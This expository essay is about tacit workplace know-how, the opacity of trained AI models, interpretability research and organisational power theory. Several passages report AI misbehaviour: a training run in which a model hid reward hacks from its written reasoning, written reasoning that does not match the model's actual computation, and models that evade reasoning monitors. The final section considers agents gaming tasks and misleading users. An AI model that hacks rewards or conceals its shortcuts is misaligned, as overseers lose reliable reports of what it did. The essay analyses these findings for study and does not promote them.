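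Half of the participants then decided whether human colleagues could reuse this material, and 30 of the 31 agreed. The other half decided whether AI systems could reuse it, and 23 of the 30 agreed. Those who agreed to AI reuse released most of what they had produced. Like the people sharing with colleagues, they were least willing to release their conversations. Both groups worried about privacy and about remarks being taken out of context, so their reluctance was more a matter of discretion than of guarding expertise.

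Their reasons for caution differed more clearly. People in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them, and five of them mentioned fear of being replaced, compared with one in the human group. They mentioned helping others half as often as the human group did. They also said they would be more willing to share if they got credit and could later correct or withdraw what they had given. Still, three-quarters had agreed without any such promise. They were paid $10 for about an hour's work on an invented case, so they may have been more generous than they would be with what they had learned over a career.

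Cullen and colleagues had already tested whether people hold back when they understand what an employer could do with recordings of their work. Participants watched a short video about AI in the workplace, and a randomly chosen group saw a version explaining that firms can train AI on data from monitoring their staff. That group scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share their know-how with their employer. Their behaviour changed much less, which suggests that what people say they would withhold is a poor guide to what they withhold when asked. Many participants earned extra money by answering surveys, and the researchers asked to use their answers to train an AI that could do the same. Most agreed, and the video reduced agreement by only about 3%.

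The same paper includes a model of why acting together matters so much. Suppose two employees know the same things, and a recording of either one is enough to train an AI system worth $100,000 to their firm. If only one refuses, the firm loses nothing because it can use the other's recording. Giving each employee the right to sell their own data would not help, because neither could get a good price. If they bargain together, the firm needs their joint consent and has to share the gain. In the survey, 70% of those who had learned about AI training favoured the individual right to sell, but the model predicts that this right could leave workers worse off than if the AI did not exist.

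A trial at a large consulting firm may show how real employees handle this problem. In *Creating AI Coworkers*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) registered a plan to invite about 5,000 staff to build AI agents from their own knowledge. The firm offers employees in a random half of the teams recognition, better promotion prospects and some intellectual property they can take with them if they leave. A survey also lets employees make their decision to take part depend on how many similar colleagues do. The registration gives no results, and the trial is due to end in July 2027.

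### Learning from the record instead

People in all of these studies had a choice, but an employer may not need to offer one. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 5,000 customer support workers whose firm introduced an assistant trained on the conversations of its most successful staff. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most. The best workers did not have to explain their methods, and perhaps could not have done so, because the firm recorded their conversations with customers.

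This weakens the first condition of guarding. An operator who watches a mechanic sees a few repairs and may not know what to look for, but a firm can train a model on thousands of recorded cases. Refusing to explain doesn't protect workers' know-how if their work leaves a detailed enough record. Workers also have difficulty avoiding being recorded. Cullen and colleagues cite an OECD survey in which 90% of the US firms that collected data on their workers said staff could not opt out. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that someone who wants to withhold corrections and examples from an AI assistant may have to stop using it, and so fall behind coworkers who do use it.

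Workers can still withhold know-how that the employer's records don't capture. The pharmaceutical technician said he and his colleague relied on noises, smells and heat, and hardly used the computer system. A log of commands would have captured very little of that. Workers can also move useful information out of the employer's sight. About 60% of the people in Cullen and colleagues' survey had work-related information in personal messages or personal AI prompt histories, though most presumably didn't put it there to hide it.

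Researchers disagree about how much a better record would capture. Sundaresan argues that an AI assistant's memory can approximate relational tacit knowledge, but not bodily skill or the shared understanding of a community. Cullen and colleagues mention a surgical robot that learned suturing from videos of operations. The two claims are compatible, because a video records movements that a written memory does not. But given the robot, it is risky for workers to assume that a skill is safe because it is physical.

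Once a firm has the record, a worker is unlikely to get the know-how back. Ekelhart and colleagues trace how a support worker's correction of an AI answer could become a log entry, then a training example, then a small change in a model's weights, and finally part of a successor system. The firm can delete the log entry, but it cannot reliably remove one person's contribution from the weights, and it cannot read the worker's reasons there. It may then be able to use know-how that nobody in the organization can explain.

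### Someone to bargain with

When workers hold the know-how themselves, a manager can usually find out who they are. He can offer them money, credit or a promotion. He can also try to persuade them that they will not lose their jobs by sharing what they know, hire contractors to replace them, or wait for them to retire. Each of these may fail, and the tobacco managers could do few of them, but they all require a person or group to deal with.

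When that person leaves, the employer escapes their leverage but may also lose the know-how. Manuals remain, along with whatever apprentices have learned, but the employer is more likely to lose the settings of a particular machine, the memory of why somebody changed them, and the ability to recognize a fault that the manuals don't cover. An AI system trained on the person's work may preserve some of their performance, but the firm can no longer ask them why they did something or whether it still makes sense. At the pharmaceutical plant, the engineers waited three weeks before they asked the technician about the nozzle, and if he had retired by then, they would have had to keep looking without him.

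## Why a trained model is opaque although nobody hides its workings

A firm that trains a model on its best technicians' work gets a very long list of weights. A computer program produces the list, starting from random numbers. It measures how wrong the model's output is, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. No person writes the list, and the model works whether or not anyone understands it.

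### How training sets the weights

Suppose a factory wants to predict how many hours a stoppage will last. It has two facts to go on: how many parts have jammed, and how many weeks ago someone last cleaned the machine. A very simple model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds the results:

prediction = w₁ × jammed parts + w₂ × weeks since cleaning

The weights start at random values, say w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.3. The first stoppage in the factory's log had two jammed parts, came one week after cleaning, and lasted 3 hours. The model predicts 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7 hours, which is 2.3 hours too low.

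The program scores the prediction by squaring the error, which gives 5.29. It then works out a slope for each weight, meaning how fast the squared error would change if that weight rose a little and the other stayed put. For a weight that multiplies an input x, calculus gives the slope as 2 × (prediction − actual) × x. That is −9.2 for w₁ and −4.6 for w₂. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the error. The program moves each weight a small way against its slope, here by 0.05 times the slope:

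- w₁ becomes 0.5 + 0.05 × 9.2 = 0.96
- w₂ becomes −0.3 + 0.05 × 4.6 = −0.07

The model now predicts 0.96 × 2 − 0.07 × 1 = 1.85 hours. That is still too low, but the error has halved, from 2.3 hours to 1.15. The program then adjusts the weights for the next stoppage in the log, which may push them a different way. After many rounds they settle at values that fit the log about as well as this formula can.

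Nobody had to decide what w₁ should be. In a model this small, someone could still work out afterwards that w₁ is the number of hours the model adds for each jammed part, because it applies to only one named fact. Even one extra step makes this harder. Suppose the model first combines the two facts into an intermediate value, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by a third weight, v, to get the prediction. The intermediate value, a neuron, has no name because nobody chose what it would stand for. The first two weights also stop meaning anything on their own, since doubling both and halving v leaves every prediction the same.

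A large language model has billions of weights and many layers of neurons, each working on the results of earlier layers. Developers first train it on passages of text. The model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and its error is large if it gave a low probability to the one that came next. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly at once to reduce it. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further by scoring its answers and adjusting the weights in a similar way.

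The people who train a model can explain the many choices they make, such as how many layers to use, what text to include and how to measure error. But no step in training requires or uses knowledge of what a particular weight means. The World Economic Forum's *Asking computers to explain their decisions* (2016) described how, with the much smaller networks of the time, computer scientists often had no idea what the final settings were, and could hardly have turned them into a description of how the system decided even if they had known.

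*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper on machine learning in astronomy, cites the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns. The learning procedure can be described on one page, but it is much harder to find out what a large network has learned. Developers knew this when they adopted the method, and for some tasks they could have used simpler models that people can follow. They therefore accepted the opacity as a side effect, and they could not remove it by sharing what they know.

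### Several kinds of opacity in one system

A person who asks why a computer system turned her down may get no explanation for quite different reasons. In a 2016 article on machine-learning algorithms, Jenna Burrell separated three:

- A company or government keeps the workings secret.
- The person lacks the technical training to follow them.
- The workings do not match the way people reason. Training adjusts a huge number of weights together to reduce error, and nothing ensures that the result will break down into steps or concepts that a person could follow, even an expert with full access.

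According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell distinguished the three kinds of opacity because each calls for a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, and education or a good adviser helps with the second kind, but neither does much about the third.

Even a competent engineer may fail to understand a model because it has too many connections to check, or because its developer retrains it every few weeks or months. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) calls this opacity in practice. Opacity in principle means that no human is in a position to understand the system at all. Wood and Rebera think virtually every system trained on large datasets has both kinds. Opacity in practice is hard to dispute, but recent interpretability research gives some reason to doubt that these systems are also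 opaque in principle.

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) sorts opacity by who cannot see through it. With shallow opacity, the person affected does not know how the system reached its output, but the institution using it could find out and tell her. Müller regards this as a matter of power. With standard or "black box" opacity, the experts cannot explain the output either. With deep opacity, they could not possibly know.

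The opacity of a large trained neural network is mostly what Müller calls standard opacity, although "deep opacity" sounds like the right name for it. His argument for deep opacity is about data. Nobody can tell what a set of records might reveal without knowing every method that people will ever apply to it and every other dataset they will combine it with. People have often released databases they thought were anonymous, only for someone to find a way to identify the individuals in them. Müller is not quite consistent about where standard opacity ends. He writes that it concerns what experts can know even after research, but then introduces deep opacity by contrasting it with cases of opacity that an expert can overcome.

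All of these can occur in one system. One of Müller's examples is a bank that declines a credit card application. Suppose the bank bought its scoring model, a neural network, from a supplier, and also refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than a year.

| What is unclear | To whom | Kind of opacity | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the bank has a rule about addresses | The applicant | Secrecy (Burrell), shallow (Müller) | The bank could tell her |
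| What the model's error rates imply for people like her | The applicant and the branch manager | Lack of technical training (Burrell) | A statistician could explain them |
| Why the network gave her a score of 0.41 instead of 0.60 | Everyone, including the supplier's engineers | Mismatch with human reasoning (Burrell), standard (Müller) | Interpretability research, or a simpler model |
| What her records could reveal in combination with other data | Everyone | Deep (Müller) | Nothing can remove it, but the bank could keep less data |

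In every case, the applicant may hear that the system has decided. She cannot tell whether the bank is unwilling or unable to explain, like the factory manager whose mechanic says he does a simple trick by feel. The bank's staff may have the same problem with the supplier if the supplier withholds some of what it knows about the model. Even if a court ordered the bank to reveal its rule and the supplier to hand over every weight, there might still be nobody who could explain the 0.41.

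### The mechanic and the model compared

| | The tobacco mechanics' repairs | A trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows how the work is done? | The mechanics | Nobody fully, though researchers know parts of it |
| Who could tell? | Any mechanic, at least in part | Nobody could explain everything. The developer could share the weights, the training data and its own test results |
| Do records exist? | Head office had manuals, but they had disappeared from the shops, and only the mechanics knew each machine's settings | The list of weights is complete and exact |
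| Does inspection help? | Probably, since the mechanics forbade operators to make adjustments | Yes, but it is slow and gives partial answers |
| Does asking help? | Only if the mechanic is willing and able to explain | Sometimes. The model produces an explanation, but it may be inaccurate |

The biggest difference is in how much the records explain. The missing manuals, though incomplete, would have taught a foreman something, but an engineer could read all of the model's weights without learning why the bank turned the applicant down.

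Inspection is more promising, because researchers can experiment on a model in ways that no manager could experiment on a mechanic. They can record the activity of every neuron, switch some of them off, and run the same case a thousand times with one detail changed. The main obstacle has been the amount of work. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that people needed a few hours to understand what the company's tools showed about a prompt of only tens of words. Even then, the tools captured only part of what the model was doing.

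### Why a model's own explanation may be wrong

A language model will usually explain its answers when asked, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations may not match the computation behind the answer, because training rewards text that scores well and does not normally check for a match. One way to test written reasoning is to insert a mistake and see whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably did not depend on that reasoning.

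*Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) cites research by Lanham and colleagues for the finding that a model's written reasoning often fails to reflect how it got its answer. The essay says such reasoning conceals the opacity underneath. That may fairly describe the effect on readers, but an explanation can be wrong without anyone meaning to conceal anything. A manager who discovers that a mechanic gave a false reason can ask what the mechanic hoped to gain, but that question may have no answer when a model's explanation is false.

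Asking a model about itself is still somewhat useful. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that models have a limited set of internal representations that they can report on and use flexibly in reasoning, while much more processing happens automatically outside this set. If that is right, a model's answer to a question about itself could be accurate about some of its processing and miss the rest. This resembles Polanyi's cyclist, who can say where he is going but not how he keeps his balance. But researchers can examine some of a model's representations directly and compare them with what it wrote.

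Questioning a model, or reading what it writes, may become less informative as models improve, even if their developers would prefer the opposite. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It added that OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

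### How much researchers can now read

To understand how a network works, researchers first need to find parts of it that have a clear meaning. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but for years most researchers thought that single neurons mixed too many unrelated concepts. In one image model, the same neuron responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks have more concepts to represent than neurons, so they use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second model instead.

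Cammarata used to accept this explanation. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. He now mostly blames poor tools and the design of early networks. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

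Cammarata thinks many neurons only look jumbled because their functions have expanded by association. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated. This explains that neuron well, but it also shows how much the 90% figure depends on what counts as one function. Cammarata himself says that the figure changes with such choices and that people should treat it as a rough guide.

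His colleagues then ran more formal tests on a related model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could distinguish passages that the neuron responded to from random text with 95% accuracy, though distinguishing them from near misses would be harder. They found, however, that some neurons do mix meanings.

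*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it respond. One neuron responds to two unrelated topics, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but contributes the name "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still read the fact even though it is spread across them.

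A model with readable parts can still be very hard to explain because so many of them are at work at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Tigges and colleagues, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each word, or piece of a word, to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply also noted that Tigges and colleagues had left a permanently active group of neurons untouched, and that including this group raises the share of active neurons their model kept from 8% to about 18%.

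Narrower questions involve far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. In another task, they found small groups of neurons that handled single steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by adjusting them. A researcher may therefore get a good explanation of why a model wrote "are" instead of "is", but recommending a particular repair involves many such steps, and the neuron studies do not show how to put them together.

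The neurons in these studies also belong to only one kind of layer. Language models have attention layers too, which carry information from one word to another, and a full explanation would have to cover both. Describing what a neuron does also does not explain why training produced it or show how it will behave on untested inputs. Most of this work used open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests that at least some of it would carry over to the leading laboratories' own models, but notes that outsiders cannot check because the designs are not public.

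A partial reading can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that someone had trained further. They also found that most of the methods they examined for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead. Neurons were better than a keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually not as good as classifiers trained for the purpose. Lindsey's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work, but now gives priority to practical research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

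Such progress could change a model's type of opacity. The bank in the example cannot now explain the score of 0.41. If its supplier could find the reason for a few dollars and the bank chose not to ask, the opacity would be shallow by Müller's definition, because the bank could find out if it wanted to. Someone would then be responsible for the applicant's not knowing the reason, even though the model's weights had not changed.

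### A penalty that made a model's reasoning less informative

Developers can also make a model harder to understand by mistake. During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly (reward hacking), such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

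A model can avoid a penalty like this by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less. The training procedure does not favour the honest option. It moves the weights towards whatever lowers the penalty. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training.
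- Features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused any of the extra hacking, which might have increased anyway as the model got better at finding shortcuts. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. Even at the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning was still useful as a guide, though less reliable than before.

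The tobacco mechanics made the maintenance instructions disappear because they benefited from other people's ignorance. Google had nothing to gain from a model that left its shortcuts out of its written reasoning, and the people running the training would have wanted to know about them. But anyone who read only that reasoning would have seen mentions of hacking fall by more than half, and might well have concluded that the penalty was working.

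Cheng gave another example of something developers can miss if they do not look for it. An earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability did not exist yet. Google could see the problem with the accidental penalty because it had also examined the solutions, and it now cites that episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

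## Whether leverage requires someone who can withhold

It takes more than other people's ignorance for hidden workings to give someone leverage. Five things have to be true, and all of them were true of the tobacco mechanics:

- Others need the result. A production worker whose machine stayed broken for long could end up doing odd jobs for less pay.
- Few people can supply it. Only the mechanics knew how to repair the machines, and the factory's director could not hire anyone else.
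- Someone can grant or refuse it. A mechanic had a good deal of choice about when to come and how quickly to work.
- That person wants something. The mechanics wanted to work without supervision and to have a say in what other people did.
- The others know this. Everyone could see when a machine had stopped, and they knew whose goodwill they needed.

Secrecy helped the mechanics mainly by keeping repairers scarce. It also let each mechanic withhold explanations, but a production worker just wanted her machine running. An explanation mattered to her only if it would let her manage without him.

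Workers can have leverage without any secrets. In *Doing power work*, Clegg recalls labouring for a team of joiners before he became a sociologist of power. The joiners had an agreement not to work in "inclement" weather, which nobody had defined. When it began to snow lightly one day, their leader took everyone back to the hut for tea. The project manager came to ask why they had stopped, and learned that they were earning hardly any bonus, which they blamed on his poor organization of the site. They were using the weather rule to put pressure on him without starting a formal dispute. They had leverage because he needed work that they could refuse to do, and he could negotiate with them to resume it. Negotiation would not have helped if heavier snow had stopped the site.

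Suppose a factory relies on a model instead of a mechanic to diagnose its faults. The factory needs the diagnoses, but the model's opacity does not make them scarce. A mechanic's replacement had to learn what he knew, but a person can copy a model's weights without understanding them. If the diagnoses are scarce, it is probably because a supplier keeps the only copies of the weights.

An ordinary model also can't hold out for something in return. It produces an output whenever someone runs it. It may decline certain requests, such as one for help with a weapon, but its developers trained it to do that, and the user normally has nothing to offer the model in exchange for its help. Whatever leverage exists therefore belongs to the people who control access to the model, though some AI agents may be different.

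### Departments that cope with uncertainty

The best-known general version of Crozier's idea began with a footnote in a 1962 textbook. As Hickson recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, the footnote mentioned a forthcoming book by Crozier, which suggested that power goes to those who can control areas of uncertainty. Hickson proposed to four colleagues at the University of Alberta that they develop this into something they could test.

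The result was strategic contingencies theory. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, tried to explain the power of whole departments instead of individuals and their bosses. What one department does often limits or disrupts what another can do. They argued that a department gains power by controlling things of this kind that others depend on, and that its control comes from a combination of three conditions:

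- It copes with uncertainty. A sales department that brings in steady orders when demand is erratic, for instance, saves the factory from sudden changes of plan.
- It is hard to replace. A company's lawyers will have little power if an outside firm could do all their work at an acceptable price.
- It is central. Many other departments have dealings with it (pervasiveness), and the organization suffers quickly if it stops work (immediacy).

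In 1974, Hinings, Hickson and two colleagues published a test of what makes departments powerful. They chose small breweries and then packaging factories, because these all had the same easily understood departments. According to Lucas (1983), in *Organizational Power and the Information Services Department*, the test covered four departments in each of seven firms. Coping with uncertainty mattered most, followed by immediacy, being hard to replace, and pervasiveness. But coping was not enough on its own. Powerful departments tended to score high or moderate on more than one condition, and immediacy counted most when the urgent work also reduced uncertainty for others. With only 28 departments in two kinds of business, the exact order of importance may not hold elsewhere.

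Lucas expected the theory to show that computer departments were powerful. Other departments relied on them, and their staff documented their systems so badly that newcomers would have struggled to take over. He asked 136 managers in 40 plants, belonging to three manufacturing companies, to rate five departments on scales from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings:

| Department | Power | Others depend on it | Hard to replace | Severity of a disruption |
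|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.70 | 5.64 | 4.96 | 6.53 |
| Engineering | 5.10 | 4.49 | 5.25 | 5.31 |
| Marketing | 4.71 | 3.95 | 4.55 | 5.06 |
| Accounting | 3.86 | 5.43 | 4.17 | 4.26 |
| Computers | 3.43 | 4.72 | 4.35 | 4.68 |

The computer department ranked last in power, although managers rated it highly for helping them cope with uncertainty in general. Coping still had the strongest link with power across the departments. Some of that link may come from the questionnaire, because Lucas's measure of power included preventing disruptions and solving problems, which is close to what he meant by coping.

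The ratings for accounting suggest that being needed is not enough to give a department power. Managers said they depended on accounting almost as much as on production, but they thought it was the easiest department to replace and that a disruption there would do the least harm. Across the five departments, power follows these two ratings more closely than dependence, though five departments are too few to prove much.

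Lucas also suspected that computer departments had more power than people realized. Most of their programs ran without trouble, so managers did not notice how many of their own staff relied on the programs, and often the head of the computer department didn't either. A department can hardly bargain over a service if neither side knows how much depends on it.

Later studies gave the theory mixed support. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version, in which how much power the theory's conditions bring depends on how far someone controls what others need. *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* found that executives who coped with the main demand of their industry's environment had high power.

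Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, concluded that a department's power comes from its place in the whole flow of work, not from the balance of dependence between it and any other department. This does not establish that a model can hold power, even if all of an organization's work passes through it, because people staffed the departments in all of these studies. The brewers and the accountants could have stopped work, so the studies cannot show whether coping with uncertainty brings power to something that cannot refuse.

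### Who decided that they would be needed?

Stewart Clegg, a doctoral student of Hickson's, began by trying to repeat the study at a brewery in Halifax. In *Tales of power*, an interview by Clegg and Berti, he recalls that the senior managers seemed nervous. About a week later, the press reported that a much larger brewer was taking the company over, and Clegg thought the managers had let him in because they assumed he knew about it. He also came to feel that the managers used different categories from the theory's.

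Clegg argued in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that the theory explains how managers influence one another but takes for granted the context of power in which they do so. In the case of the takeover, a questionnaire might have shown that the production department had more say than the accountants, but not that the brewery's owners had the power to sell the company.

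He was also scathing about using questionnaires to study power. He objected that researchers often ask about hypothetical situations and then average the answers, which removes the context needed to make sense of them. Hickson thought his project had produced clear results, but he was modest about the theory itself, which he said "draws together the intuitively obvious" in a form people could use.

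Hickson and Clegg may both be right, because they asked different questions. Hickson asked why one department in an existing organization has more say than another, and Clegg asked who had set it up that way. Clegg's question is relevant to the mechanics, whose position depended on rules that prevented a director from hiring a rival repairer, and also to AI. A firm that rents a model instead of holding its own copy is deciding who will be able to refuse it service, and it may do so before anyone depends on the model.

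### Causing uncertainty is not enough

In the tobacco factories, the machines and the uneven raw material caused the stoppages, but the mechanics had the power because they could end them. A computer system can reduce one uncertainty and cause another, which raises the question of who can cope with the new one.

Lucas gives the example of a department that used to prepare budget statements by hand. If the work ran late, the department's manager could arrange overtime or hire temporary staff. Once a computer did the work, she could only wonder whether the computer department would finish on time and get the figures right. The new system created an uncertainty that only the computer department could cope with, so that department gained some power over her.

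An opaque model may create new uncertainty that nobody can cope with. Suppose a foreman plans his shifts using a model's predictions of how long each stoppage will last. The predictions are usually good, so he has less to worry about than before, but occasionally one is badly wrong, and nobody can tell in advance which. An engineer who could pick out the bad predictions would have something the foreman needed, much as the mechanics did. If nobody can, the foreman is still exposed to the errors, but no one's goodwill would protect him from them.

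In *Actors and Systems*, Crozier and Friedberg (1980) called uncertainty the basic resource in any bargaining. They thought the advantage goes to people whose situation, resources or competence let them cope with it. But they added that sometimes none of the people concerned can deal with a problem as they are currently organized. In that case, those people strike no bargain and ignore the problem.

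Someone may still benefit from the uncertainty a model adds, for instance by becoming the person who interprets its outputs for everyone else, as police intelligence officers have done. That person has leverage because others believe he can reduce their uncertainty, whether or not he understands the model.

Deliberately created uncertainty is an apparent exception to this, but the people who create it can usually end it as well. Gibbons and Chung (1995), in *Defining Uncertainty*, note that some theorists think creating uncertainty can bring strategic benefits. Crozier and Friedberg also describe "artificial" uncertainties, such as those that come from controlling who gets information, which can offset the power of people who handle technical problems. A manager who keeps his staff guessing about promotions has leverage because he can decide to promote them. Someone who accidentally starts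 a landslide and can't clear the road has created a lot of uncertainty but has nothing to offer the drivers stuck behind it.

### What a refusal is worth

Suppose a stoppage costs a factory 1,000 a day. The factory's own mechanic can repair the machine in one day, so the stoppage costs 1,000 if he cooperates. If he refuses, the factory has to call an outsider, who needs four days and charges 500, so the total is 4 × 1,000 + 500 = 4,500. The mechanic's cooperation saves the factory 3,500, and because he can refuse, he could demand up to that much on top of his wages before the outsider became cheaper.

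Now suppose somebody finds the missing manual. Another employee could use it to finish the repair in a day and a half, at a cost of 1,500. The mechanic is as skilled as before, and the factory loses just as much for each day the machine stands idle, but the most he can demand has fallen to 500.

These figures are upper limits. If the mechanic and the factory split the saving evenly, he would get 1,750 without the manual and 250 with it. He might settle for less if he has to work beside the same people for years, as the tobacco mechanics did. Large demands also encourage the other side to look for alternatives. With ten stoppages a year, a mechanic who took the full 3,500 each time would cost the factory an extra 35,000 a year, and if it was allowed to hire, it could probably train a second repairer for less. Crozier and Friedberg make the same point about priests. Once a parish priest could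 leave the Church without suffering for it, the bishop had much less power over him.

Suppose next that the factory depends on a model and would lose 4,500 without it, even after switching to the best alternative. If the model runs on a supplier's computers and the supplier can switch it off, the supplier can demand up to 4,500 on top of the normal price. If the factory has its own copy, and the right and equipment to run it, the supplier's refusal costs the factory nothing.

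| What the factory relies on | Cost if the other party cooperates | Cost if the other party refuses | Most that anyone could demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanic, without a manual | 1,000 | 4,500 | 3,500, by the mechanic |
| A mechanic, with a manual | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500, by the mechanic |
| A model that a supplier can switch off | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500, by the supplier |
| A model that the factory holds | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

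The factory that holds its own copy of the model can still lose 4,500, for example if all its copies fail on a new kind of machine. That would cost the factory as much as a supplier's refusal, but it would give nobody bargaining power unless someone knew how to fix the model and could charge for it.

Someone may still have leverage over whoever holds a copy of the model. If only one engineer knows how to keep it running, she is in much the same position as the mechanic. Like the mechanic, she can lose that leverage by writing down what she does, even if nobody understands the weights.

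Opacity adds to a supplier's leverage only if understanding the model would give the customer a cheaper alternative than any it already has. Suppose that, in the example, engineers understood the model well enough to build a replacement for 2,000. The supplier could then demand only 2,000, so the model's opacity is worth up to 2,500 to the supplier, even though the supplier did not choose it. But if a rival offers a similar model and switching costs 300, the supplier can demand no more than 300, however opaque both models are.

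The mechanics' secrecy gave them leverage because explaining repairs was the cheapest way to train another mechanic. A model's opacity often provides no such leverage, because the cheapest replacement is usually a copy or a competitor's product, and neither requires anyone to understand how the model works.

### Can there be power that nobody intends?

Philosophers and sociologists disagree about whether power requires intention. Bertrand Russell defined power in 1938 as the production of intended effects. The sociologist Dennis Wrong later defined it as the capacity of some people to produce intended and foreseen effects on others. Such definitions are attractive because they separate power from the effects people have on each other by accident. A driver whose car breaks down in a tunnel may delay thousands of people, but it would be odd to say she has power over them. On this view, a model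 without intentions has no power, however much people rely on it.

Other accounts of power do not require the person who holds it to have a plan. Emerson equated one side's power with the other side's dependence, so the child in his playground example gains power just by finding a second friend, whether or not he realizes it.

According to Clegg and Kornberger in *Strategy, Strategizing and Making Things Strategic*, earlier writers on power had studied who wins when people make decisions, and then how issues stay off the agenda. In 1974, Steven Lukes added a third dimension, in which people accept arrangements against their interests because they have come to see them as their own choice. This kind of power could operate without open conflict.

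Clegg and Kornberger object that somebody then has to decide what people's real interests are. If workers say they are content with an arrangement, a researcher who follows Lukes may treat their answer as a sign of how strong the power over them is, which makes the theory very hard to disprove. Dependence on a model would raise the same problem, because staff who say they are happy to follow its advice may have been misled or may have found that the advice is good.

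Even Lukes, who allowed that people can exercise power without meaning to and by doing nothing, held that they must have been able to act differently. A supplier whose customers have stopped looking for alternatives could meet this requirement without having planned anything. It is much less clear that a model could, if it only produces an output when someone runs it.

Some researchers count objects as actors. Clegg and Kornberger describe approaches, partly inspired by actor-network theory, that give devices as well as people a role in strategy. A device can change what people do, as when a foreman replans his shifts around a model's predictions. One can call that power, but it is not leverage, because the foreman has adapted to the model, as a farmer adapts to the weather, without conceding anything to it.

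People sometimes make concessions that no one has demanded. In *Doing power work*, Clegg cites the rule of anticipated reactions, under which weaker people may not raise an issue because they expect stronger people to respond badly. A production worker might do a mechanic small favours for years without being asked, because she thinks he notices and could treat her differently if she stopped.

Someone can have leverage without a scheme, or even without knowing where it comes from, but they must care what they get and be able to act differently depending on whether they get it. A manager can offer a mechanic more money, and the child in the playground can play with his other friend. If nothing people could offer would change what happens, they may be badly exposed, but they have nobody to bargain with.

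### Could an AI agent use dependence as leverage?

A good objection to this argument is that some AI systems now do more than answer questions. Agents pursue goals over long tasks, choose their own intermediate steps and sometimes game the task, as the model did in Google's training run with the accidental penalty. If agents can pursue goals their users did not choose, they might come to want something their users could grant.

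Gaming a task is different from bargaining. An agent that takes a shortcut does best if nobody notices. A mechanic who wants something in return for a repair has to make sure people know he might refuse, or they will not give him anything. Evidence that agents game their tasks therefore shows that they can pursue the wrong goal, and perhaps that they can mislead people, but not that they can obtain concessions.

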